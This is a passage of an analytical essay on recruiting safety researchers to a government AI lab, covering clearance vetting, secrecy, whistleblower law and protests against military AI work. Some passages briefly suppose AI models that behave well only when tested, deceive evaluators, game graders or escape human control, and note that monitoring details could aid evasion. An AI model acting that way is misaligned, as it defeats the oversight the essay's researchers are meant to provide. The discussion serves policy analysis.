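|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 40% | 85% | 60% | 126 |
| Most can start work early | 40% | 85% | 90% | 190 |
| Many non-citizens can join | 70% | 85% | 60% | 221 |
| Both changes | 70% | 85% | 90% | 332 |

Using the higher count of safety staff at the frontier labs raises the 620 to about 900 and the first row to 184. If 200 senior researchers in the world can run a large testing programme, about 41 of them are eligible under the present rules.

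The researcher can stay in her old job and keep her salary while the government investigates her. But she has to put off other plans, and a rival offer can arrive during the eight-month wait. The people with the best outside options are likely to drop out first.

### Whether the filter is neutral towards concern about safety

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a state lab and 100 of them are seriously worried about advanced AI. If 20% of each group passes, the worried make up 10% of the staff. If only 12% of the worried pass, against 20% of the rest, their share falls to about 6%, even though nobody was rejected for being worried. The council's quarterly reports give times and totals but don't break down outcomes by applicants' opinions, so the real pass rates are open to debate.

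Foreign-born researchers are the largest group at risk, but they skew the result only if their share of safety researchers differs from their share of other AI staff. Harris and Harris would especially scrutinize researchers with family in China, including some American citizens of Chinese origin, because they say Chinese intelligence puts pressure on relatives there. A lab that applied this advice crudely would lose loyal citizens because of their ancestry.

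The written rules pose less of a problem for activists. The regulations on fitness for federal work concern attempts to overthrow the government by force, which do not include petitioning against an AI company. An applicant arrested for blocking a company's entrance would have to explain the arrest, but it would not automatically disqualify them.

Whistleblowers can have more trouble getting a clearance, because the guideline on protected information also covers a private employer's confidential material. Harris and Harris recall that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, who had written a memo criticising its security, over an alleged leak. An adjudicator would have to ask about a dismissal like that, so a state lab that wants people who raise the alarm might find that some of the best candidates are the hardest to clear.

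Others would refuse to apply because they object to the investigation itself. The Performance Accountability Council admits that many qualified candidates have given up on government work rather than go through vetting, though it attributes this to delays and paperwork rather than principle. A weapons-grade project would be more intrusive, and Harris and Harris envisage monitoring staff communications and reviewing personal phones and laptops. People who distrust state power enough to refuse this are probably also the most likely to challenge a director.

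Some safety researchers might welcome strict vetting. Several of the insiders whom Harris and Harris interviewed were worried because their labs' security was so poor. The pair suspect that many of the best researchers would put up with vetting because they see their work as a calling. But Dean Ball, a policy researcher quoted in AI Frontiers, expects top engineers to join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota. He is talking more about location than vetting, though a secure project could well involve both.

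### Losing a clearance

A cleared researcher's job depends on permission that the government can revoke. Continuous checks produce an alert when, for example, she is arrested or runs into debt, and an unresolved alert can stop her from moving to another programme. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors complain that nobody can tell them how long an alert will take to resolve.

An agency that wants to revoke a clearance normally has to give written reasons and allow a reply and an appeal. Federal law also forbids using a clearance to punish a whistleblower. But the agency can suspend access before the holder has a chance to reply, and adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision.

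Suppose a researcher reports signs of deception in a model a week before its planned release, and her director disagrees. The security office then finds that she failed to report a foreign friend, and suspends her access for four months while it investigates. She may eventually regain access, but the lab will already have decided about the model without her. She would also find it very hard to show that the timing was deliberate, and it may not have been.

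Scientists remember the case of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War. In October 1949 he chaired a committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead with the bomb in January 1950. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and in December the commission suspended his clearance. Most of its charges concerned his links with communists before and during the war, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision.

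Oppenheimer asked for a hearing instead of letting his consultancy end quietly. It ran for about four weeks in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer had read FBI files that the defence could not see, and the FBI had listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. His lead counsel had no clearance and had to leave the room during classified testimony. The three-member board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as one reason. The commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his contract was due to expire. It based its decision on his character and associations, and said his opinions about the bomb had played no part.

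That is hard to believe in full, because the commission had known about most of those associations when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. Since then he had lost a policy argument and made an enemy of Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman. But Oppenheimer also admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviets, a lie that would trouble an adjudicator today. In 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the process had been unfair.

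When Oppenheimer lost his clearance, he lost his influence over weapons policy because he could no longer see the secrets it depended on. But he kept his main job as head of the Institute for Advanced Study, which didn't require a clearance. A full-time researcher at a state lab who lost her clearance would lose her job as well as her influence. If the state project had absorbed the private labs, she would also have nowhere else to work on frontier models, and she would know this whenever she considered objecting.

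### Ways around the filter

Interim clearances are the simplest remedy. They can shorten the wait by several months, but experts told LawAI that some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that they can do little useful work. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of all the workers the government vets start on a preliminary decision, but only about half of agencies supplied data, and the total includes many people in low-risk jobs. Permission to start work also does not include access to classified information. A state lab would have to either give newcomers early access to its models, at a real risk of theft, or pay them while they waited.

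LawAI's main proposal in its 2025 report on hiring for emergencies is a reserve corps of specialists who would complete vetting in advance, keep their ordinary jobs, train together regularly and join the government in a crisis. Ordinary fast-track hiring takes three to six months, which is too slow to help if a dangerous model is already spreading. A first Top Secret clearance costs the sponsoring agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 500 reservists would cost about $2.5 million, roughly what two mid-career researchers at Anthropic earn in a year.

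A reserve corps has other, larger drawbacks. Reservists would still own shares in the companies they might have to investigate, and those companies would be least willing to lend them out during a crisis. Several researchers at frontier companies told LawAI that they would be less likely to join a corps run by the Department of Homeland Security, partly because they object to its work. Reservists could serve only 130 days a year under the status that LawAI recommends. A corps therefore could not staff a lab, but it would give one a list of people who had already been through the eight-month wait.

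LawAI also suggests shorter look-back periods for drug use and waivers for people with rare skills. These changes would raise the share of applicants who are cleared, but that is probably the least important number in the calculation. Citizenship matters more. Harris and Harris want to expand Limited Access Authorizations, which let foreigners with unusual skills see particular classified material. These authorizations go no higher than Secret, so the government would have to change the rules before a foreign researcher could work at the centre of a Top Secret project. Harris and Harris also want a faster vetting process that draws on commercial data, including advertising identifiers from people's phones. This might shorten the wait but also drive away more of the people who object to surveillance.

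The remaining option is to leave much of the work unclassified. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models from theft, told AI Frontiers that most lab work does not need direct access to the full model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Only the small groups that need this access would have to follow the strictest rules. Foreign researchers, and citizens who refuse vetting, could then develop tests on smaller models and pass them to cleared colleagues.

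Harris and Harris give a reason to doubt that a lab could keep cleared and uncleared staff separate. Some of a lab's most valuable secrets are ideas that one expert can explain to another in ten minutes, so a security officer would want to keep the two groups apart in the canteen as well as on the computers. The division would also be worse for some kinds of safety research than for others. A researcher without a clearance can design a test for deception, but somebody has to run it on the lab's newest model to learn whether that model deceives people, and the researcher might never hear the result.

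## Secrecy, publication and professional standing

A researcher with a security clearance would learn the results of her tests, but she might not be allowed to share them outside the lab. Scientists normally build their careers by sharing their findings, so secrecy is a drawback of the job. Private labs also require some secrecy.

### What publication gives a researcher

Suppose a safety researcher finds a way to catch models that behave well only when they detect signs of a test. If she publishes it, researchers elsewhere will try it on other models and tell her where it fails. This also helps her employer, which would have to pay a second team to check her work if it kept the method secret.

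Publication also shows other employers what a researcher can do. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR releases referees' reports on rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so the three researchers could compare authors whose papers were similarly good but received different decisions. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs.

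In the terms of Besley and Ghatak's model, a paper raises its author's outside option. A lab that keeps its research secret can therefore retain staff for less pay, since rivals have less evidence of how good those staff are. A recruit who expects this will want more pay at the start. Researchers who are already well known lose less from secrecy, and a famous lab's name on a CV is some evidence of ability even when the work is secret.

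Publishing a method also lets other labs adopt it. A researcher who wants AI to be safe no matter who builds it may care more about this than about her reputation. But private labs don't always publish their methods. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that companies have little reason to describe their defences in detail, while attacks on their models make good papers, so the literature can end up "attack-rich and defense-poor". Some secrecy is sensible, because a full description of how a lab monitors its models could help somebody evade the monitoring.

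### What scientists would give up to publish

Comparing salaries across jobs is a poor way to find out what publishing is worth to scientists. Suppose an able biologist could earn $120,000 at a company that forbids publishing and $100,000 at one that allows it, while a weaker biologist could earn $80,000 and $60,000. Each would have to give up $20,000 to publish. But if the able one joins the open company and the weaker one joins the secretive company, it looks as if open companies pay $20,000 more.

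Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing each person's job offers with one another. Among postdoctoral biologists, offers that allowed more science paid less, even when Stern left out university offers. The discount usually quoted from the study is about a quarter of salary, which for the mid-career Anthropic researcher on $425,000 would be about $106,000. That is nearly half of the $228,000 in salary she would lose by moving to the top of the General Schedule, and about a tenth of her total loss once her stock is counted. Biologists two decades ago are only a rough guide to AI researchers, but the comparison suggests that secrecy would put off fewer people than federal pay does.

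An average discount also hides large differences between people. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed over 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to look for jobs. Some would refuse almost any salary if they had to give up publishing. Among those most likely to go into industrial research, over a third would give it up without extra pay. In *The Price of Silence*, a related survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach asked for the lowest salary each person would accept with and without the right to publish, and found that some regarded publishing as a burden.

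A secretive employer could avoid paying extra by hiring people who don't care about publishing, but it would probably get weaker staff. Candidates who thought themselves able, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more pay to give up publishing. So did those who wanted to contribute to society, which is a problem for a state lab that hopes to recruit public-spirited people. However, the candidates were answering hypothetical questions and may have misjudged their own ability. Public-spirited researchers might also accept not publishing if they believed a government would act on their findings.

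### Control over the work

Scientists also value choosing what they work on. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, modelled an idea that has to pass through several stages before it earns anything. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that she may enjoy more but doesn't advance the idea. She prefers the practical approach with probability α. She will work for a wage R if she can choose her approach, and having to take the one she likes less is as bad for her as losing z.

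A university lets her choose. It pays R and gets practical work only a fraction α of the time. A firm insists on the practical approach and has to pay R + (1 − α)z, because there is a 1 − α chance that she will dislike it. If completing the stage is worth V, then with one scientist the expected gains are:

- University: αpV − R
- Firm: pV − R − (1 − α)z

The firm's control makes a difference only when the researcher would otherwise have chosen the alternative. In those cases the gain is pV and the loss is z, so the firm does better whenever pV is greater than z.

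Suppose R is $100,000, z is $250,000 and α is 0.6, so that the firm has to pay $200,000. If practical work is worth $200,000 on average, the firm breaks even and the university gains $20,000. If it is worth $1 million, the university gains $500,000 and the firm $800,000. Success at an early stage is worth little because the later stages may still fail. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug worth $10 billion that has passed one stage out of ten. If the chance of passing the other nine is one in a thousand, that first success is worth about $10 million. They conclude that early research is often better done in universities and late research in firms.

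Safety research includes both directed and open-ended work. A lab that has to test a model before next week's release cannot let its testers pursue whatever interests them. The case for letting researchers choose their own direction is stronger in work on detecting deception in far more capable models, because nobody yet knows which approach would succeed.

Being public would not by itself let a state lab pay scientists as little as universities do. Universities can pay less because they can credibly promise not to direct scientists' work, and Aghion and colleagues suspect that the promise is credible because university administrators gain little from close supervision. The director of a state lab racing another country would gain a great deal from it. Such a director might also assign everyone to the next release and nobody to longer-term questions. In an extension of Aghion and colleagues'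 model, firms do this even when the longer project would be worth more at university wages.

Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for Britain's AI Security Institute and became its chief scientist, found more freedom in government than expected. In *Reflections on AISI*, written shortly before leaving to start a nonprofit, Irving recalls thinking that most of the important safety work belonged inside companies, and calls this "a bad take". Irving now thinks company safety teams choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. The essay is also a recruiting pitch for the institute, but Irving had worked both there and at a company.

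### What private labs let their staff publish

AI researchers who join companies publish much less. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study of 42,000 AI researchers. Those who moved permanently from academia to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year on average, and their earnings rose by 63% relative to those of similar people who changed jobs within academia. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who moved to one of the six big companies published about 57% less five years later than those who had taken tenure-track posts. The share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026).

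Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules further in 2025. Seven current and former staff scientists told the Financial Times about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that papers the company considers strategic now wait six months. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that the company also held back work that made Google's models look weak and work that exposed flaws in OpenAI's. A safety researcher could easily produce either kind of work.

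Four people told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the economic research team's scope. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that one of those who left, Tom Cunningham, went to METR. Staff can thus leave partly over publication even when their employer pays extremely well.

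Safety teams seem to have more freedom than these stories suggest. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, advertised jobs on DeepMind's safety team in the team's public newsletter and pointed applicants to a post about its recent work. The team also encourages members to advise outside researchers, according to *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind*. At several labs, researchers argue about AI policy on social media, sometimes against their employer. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, attributes the labs' tolerance of this to the shortage of top researchers. That tolerance has limits. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

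Outsiders who test the companies' models have to negotiate what they can publish. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication until early October 2026. Anthropic responded that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves new firms' reports. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts.

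### What a government would let them publish

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes a good deal for a body that works with the intelligence services. Its *Our Research Agenda* describes how its teams test whether models can help with cyberattacks or copy themselves across the internet. The agenda leaves out details of its work on dual-use science, such as biology that could serve medicine or weapons, and states that the institute cannot publish the full scope of its methods. A researcher there might publish about as much as she would at a private lab, but a government can withdraw that freedom, as happened at the American institute when it stopped publishing.

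Classified work is much more restrictive. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, officials may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could damage national security. The order forbids them to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, or to use secrecy to hide mistakes. Under these rules, a state lab could publish general methods for testing models. But an official would decide which research was clearly related to national security, and at a lab founded to win a race, that could include almost all of the lab's work.

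A researcher with access to the most sensitive intelligence agrees to prepublication review. For the rest of her life, she must submit any paper, talk or memoir that might touch on the secret work to the government before showing it to outsiders. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government did not allege that the book contained secrets. Reviews can take months, by which time a result about an AI model may be out of date.

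Suppose that publishing all her work would be worth $100,000 a year to a researcher, and publishing part of it a proportionate amount. She could publish everything at a university, 60% at a private lab and 10% at a classified state lab. Moving to the state lab would cost her $90,000 a year if she left the university and $50,000 if she left the private lab. If the state lab kept half its safety work unclassified, moving there from the private lab would cost her $10,000 a year. These figures don't account for how long work must stay unpublished. A company's embargo may end after six months, whereas officials can classify a document for up to 25 years, and sometimes longer.

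### Compartmentalisation

Secret projects also restrict what their own staff know. In a compartmentalised project, each person sees only what her task requires, so a spy or a careless talker can reveal only a fraction of the secrets. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, America's wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, this way.

In a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy nearly led to a nuclear accident at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Most of the workers purifying uranium there did not know what it was for. Their superiors knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and made sure that the plant never held that much purified material. But nobody had told them that water slows neutrons down, which makes a much smaller amount dangerous in solution. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw how the workers were handling the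 liquid and realised that it could start a chain reaction. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge with a message from Oppenheimer that Los Alamos could not answer for the plant's safety unless its staff learned how the material behaved, and the army agreed to let them be told.

An AI lab could run into the same trouble. One team might notice that a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, and another might know that its training rewarded it for pleasing graders. Each fact is only mildly worrying by itself. Suppose each person who knew both had a 5% chance of recognising the danger. If 50 people knew both, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them recognised it. If only three managers did, the chance would be 14%. To match the 92% chance, each manager would need a 57% chance.

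The calculation treats people's insights as independent, which exaggerates the advantage of numbers, since researchers with the same training tend to miss the same things. It also leaves out theft, the main reason for compartments. But compartments would hamper safety researchers more than most staff, because their work is to notice how one part of a system affects another. A state lab could follow Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer held regular meetings for scientists from different groups to discuss one another's problems behind a guarded fence. One spy could learn far more that way, and the Soviet Union did have spies at Los Alamos.

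### The standing a state lab could offer

Secret work also gives researchers access to information they could not get elsewhere. Those at a state lab could see intelligence on what hostile governments and criminals are trying to do with AI, and use it to design better tests. Britain's institute already works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and says these partnerships give it a deep understanding of existing threats. A company knows what people attempt on its own models, but much less about a foreign weapons programme.

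Researchers in government can also influence national decisions. Within days of arriving, Irving was helping to word the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. Irving describes frequent access to very senior decision makers and says that much of the institute's influence is out of public view. Company researchers now have political influence too, so this is a less distinctive feature of government work than it was. Staff who spoke to Curi said they helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation towards working with lawmakers. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's safety team, told Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that working out what safety research to do is easier than getting a company to implement it. A state lab would have the same difficulty if its managers were in a hurry.

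Some people would regard working at a state AI lab as an honour, depending partly on who else joins. A lab that attracts a few admired scientists becomes a place where others want to work. Secrecy slows this process because outside colleagues cannot see what the lab has achieved. The Manhattan Project's scientists became famous for their work on the bomb only after August 1945, when it was no longer secret. Staff at a state AI lab might have to wait decades for public credit, and might never receive any for some of their work.

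Sauermann and Roach's surveys help to predict who would accept this exchange. People who publish mainly to advance their careers would lose most, especially junior researchers who have yet to prove themselves. A well-known senior researcher needs another paper less and would get more of the meetings with ministers. Secrecy should therefore deter her less than it deters a new PhD, whereas a pay ceiling should deter her more. People who want their peers' respect might be content with the respect of colleagues who have security clearance, if those colleagues were good enough. People who publish in order to do good are the hardest to predict. Someone who thinks the danger lies in rival labs making the same mistakes would want her methods public, while someone who thinks a single government decision will matter most might gladly work in secret to influence it.

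### Raising concerns about classified work

At a private lab, a worried researcher can go to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. More than two dozen sources spoke to Mills for an article in November 2026 about employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who feared that their labs' models were too unsafe to release. Researchers who speak out risk dismissal or a lawsuit for breach of confidentiality. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives them immunity if they confidentially report suspected lawbreaking to a government official or a lawyer, and California protects frontier-lab staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Talking to the press is riskier but not usually a crime.

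If the same facts were classified, telling a journalist could mean prison. The Espionage Act of 1917 allows up to ten years for each offence, and American courts have not accepted the defence that a disclosure served the public. A researcher at a state lab would have to use official routes, which depend on where the government puts the lab:

- In an ordinary department, the Whistleblower Protection Act lets employees report a substantial and specific danger to public safety. If the evidence is classified, the report has to go to an authorised recipient, such as the department's inspector general (its internal watchdog).
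- At a contractor that runs a laboratory for the government, staff have similar protection under a 2013 defence law, with exceptions for intelligence work.
- In an intelligence agency, a 1998 law lets employees take an "urgent concern" to Congress through the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it on.

Three weeks is a long time to wait for a complaint to reach Congress if the lab plans to deploy the model within days, and the wait can be longer. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress for about three weeks past the deadline.

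The legal definitions also fit AI badly. A researcher may believe there is a 5% chance that a model will escape human control, based on evidence her colleagues interpret differently. It is unclear whether that is a "specific" danger. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The 1998 law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and a director could easily describe a dispute over when to deploy a model as a policy disagreement. An inspector general would need expert help to judge the evidence, and many of the experts with the right clearance would work for the lab.

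British law is similarly strict. The Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public-interest defence, as the House of Lords confirmed in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer who had given documents to a newspaper. Whistleblowing law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime.

A researcher who resigned from a classified lab would still have to keep secret what she had seen there. She could say that she had left over safety, but her former colleagues could not confirm her account in public. A researcher at another lab who was considering an offer from the state would therefore have little information about its safety practices. By contrast, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he criticised its safety practices in public, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

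## Objections to military and intelligence work

A researcher at a classified lab might never learn how the government used her results. A test for deception could prevent an accident, or it could make a model reliable enough to help choose targets. She has to guess how the government will use her work when she decides whether to join.

In Besley and Ghatak's model, her guess determines θ, the value she puts on success. Suppose she values a successful test at 0.3 if the government uses it to prevent accidents and at −0.5 if it uses it for weapons she objects to. If p is the chance that it goes to weapons, then

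θ = 0.3(1 − p) − 0.5p = 0.3 − 0.8p.

Her θ is negative once p exceeds 0.375. As before, success is worth 0.6 to the lab and her outside option is poor. If she thinks both uses are equally likely, so that p is 0.5, θ is −0.1, and the lab pays a bonus of 0.35 for an effort of 0.25. If a binding limit on weapons work convinced her that p was only 0.25, θ would rise to 0.1, and the lab would get more effort (0.35) for a smaller bonus (0.25). Limits on military use could therefore save a state lab money, but only if researchers believed the lab would keep to them.

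### What people charge for work they object to

The economist Robert Frank asked Cornell students about to graduate to choose between pairs of similar jobs with different employers. As Frank (1996) reported in *What price the moral high ground?*, students who preferred teaching languages at a high school to teaching them for the CIA wanted about $19,000 a year more, on average, to take the CIA job. The median was only about $8,000, because a minority wanted a great deal more than the rest. Frank also looked at what Cornell graduates really earned. Among people of the same sex with similar courses and grades, those in jobs that others rated as more socially responsible earned substantially less, according to the review *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*

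Other wage data show a similar pattern. *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, a study of Swedish employment records, found that workers earned 10–20% less in more environmentally sustainable sectors, and that the gap was larger for highly skilled workers. *The price of morals* found that business economists earn more in sectors they find less morally satisfying. But an oil company may pay well because it is profitable. Vanessa Burbano of Columbia Business School avoided this problem with an experiment in which workers bid for the same position. Those who learned about the employer's social responsibility asked for 44% less.

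The closest evidence on objectionable work is *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024). It found that work people consider immoral pays more, both in administrative records and in a laboratory labour market that allowed a test of cause and effect. In the laboratory, the people most willing to act immorally were the most likely to take such work. Those who avoided it mainly did not want to take part themselves, whether or not their refusal changed the outcome.

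A researcher with that kind of objection dislikes holding the job but doesn't mind if the project succeeds. The lab would have to pay her more, as it would to make up for intrusive vetting, but she might work as hard as anyone once she accepted.

The premium also depends on how many people the lab needs. Suppose it can choose among 100 equally able researchers. Forty don't mind military work, 30 would want an extra $50,000 a year, 20 an extra $300,000, and 10 would refuse at any salary. The lab can't tell who minds, so it has to offer everyone the same premium.

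| Researchers hired | Premium for each | Total premium per year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | None |
| 70 | $50,000 | $3.5 million |
| 90 | $300,000 | $27 million |

Hiring the last 20 recruits adds $23.5 million a year to the lab's costs, or almost $1.2 million each, mostly because 70 colleagues who would have worked for less also get a raise. A small state lab might pay no premium, but a large one would soon run out of people who don't mind military or intelligence work, especially in the United States, where perhaps 126 technical safety researchers could get a security clearance and would wait for it.

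### The pledge against Star Wars

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was a plan announced in 1983 to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. In the spring of 1985 the SDI research office began recruiting university scientists and received about 3,000 inquiries. The office described the academic response as "immediate and overwhelming". This claim provoked opponents to organise a national pledge to show otherwise.

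The signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text kept by the American Physical Society (APS). After a year, 6,500 people had signed, 3,700 of them faculty and 2,800 graduate students, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. They included 57% of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments. The total later reached nearly 7,000, wrote the physicist John Kogut, one of the organisers, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI* reported that more than 500 British scientists, including 22 Fellows of the Royal Society, made a similar promise.

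Petitions tend to attract the people who feel most strongly, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, commissioned a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists. They opposed the programme by nearly two to one. The pledge therefore reflected the profession's opinion fairly well, but it was a poor measure of how much physicists would sacrifice, because those with no prospect of an SDI grant gave up nothing by signing. Eight Berkeley computer scientists, including Richard Karp, had expertise closer to what the programme needed, and they refused its money in the *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*. The computer scientist David Parnas gave up more than most when he resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day.

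The signers could have turned the money down quietly, as APS's *Interface with the Public* points out. They refused it publicly because they wanted to influence Congress and thought taking part would lend their universities' names to a dubious programme. Kogut argued that SDI would make nuclear war more likely while offering "only imaginary protection". A well-known safety researcher might similarly refuse to join a state lab because her presence would suggest to outsiders that the lab was safe, even if nobody there listened to her.

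The boycott didn't leave SDI short of staff. Congress gave SDI less than Reagan asked for, but technical doubts and budget deficits would have led to some of those cuts even without the boycott. Some of SDI's critics also disliked the boycott. Jack Ruina, an engineer with deep concerns about SDI's goals, urged "extreme caution" about pressing colleagues to refuse research money (Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*). Pressure from colleagues would be greater among a few hundred safety researchers, many of whom know one another, and some might stay away from a state lab mainly to keep their friends.

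### Project Maven

In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of selecting targets. About a dozen resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It also dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract.

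The protesters changed what their employer did, but the military continued Maven with other contractors. This outcome satisfied protesters who mainly wanted to stay out of weapons work, but any who wanted to keep the technology from the Pentagon achieved at most a delay.

In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, or 5% of its staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons why staff had less power by then. Layoffs had made people more worried about their jobs, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that the Maven protesters had used to organise. Google could also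 point out that its competitors were signing similar contracts.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic's management refused the military's terms. The company had already loosened its rules to allow more national security work, but its contracts still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. The company refused on 26 February, and in March the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days.

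Anthropic argued that AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated basic rights. It says the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Courts have disagreed about whether the designation was lawful. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that one version was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld another version by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected it to agree.

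OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Google followed in April. Under Google's contract, its models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Restricting use to "lawful" purposes offers less protection than it seems to, because American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice can amount to mass surveillance.

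Google and OpenAI staff signed a joint letter asking their companies to keep to Anthropic's two limits. It had about 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* appeared. It later reached nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). About 1,000 people signed a separate letter against Google's own deal. Two unions also asked Google to recognise them as representatives of around 1,000 DeepMind staff in London, Fortune (2026) reported, though not all of these staff necessarily objected.

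Far fewer people resigned. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left in March over surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation. She also said in her statement that AI has "an important role in national security" (quoted in Oreskovic, 2026). OpenAI pointed out that she was not a researcher, according to The Decoder (2026). René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google, resigned in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, followed in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). By then, the BBC had spoken to several DeepMind workers who had left or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

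Of those who explained themselves at length, only Alex Turner worked on AI safety. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes spending about two months trying to prevent the deal. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for limits and oversight, asked senior people to support it, and gathered about 250 signatures on a private petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Pentagon officials became warier of Google partly because of its employees' signatures. Google signed the contract anyway. Turner left without another job and turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Dean left Google that summer, but no public evidence links his departure to the deal.

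Turner reasoned that Google would barely notice if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but would have to listen to ten people it couldn't easily replace. A large group would also be easy to break up, since the company could offer its most senior members retention bonuses. Senior safety researchers are scarce enough to have this kind of power, although no group of them tested it in 2026.

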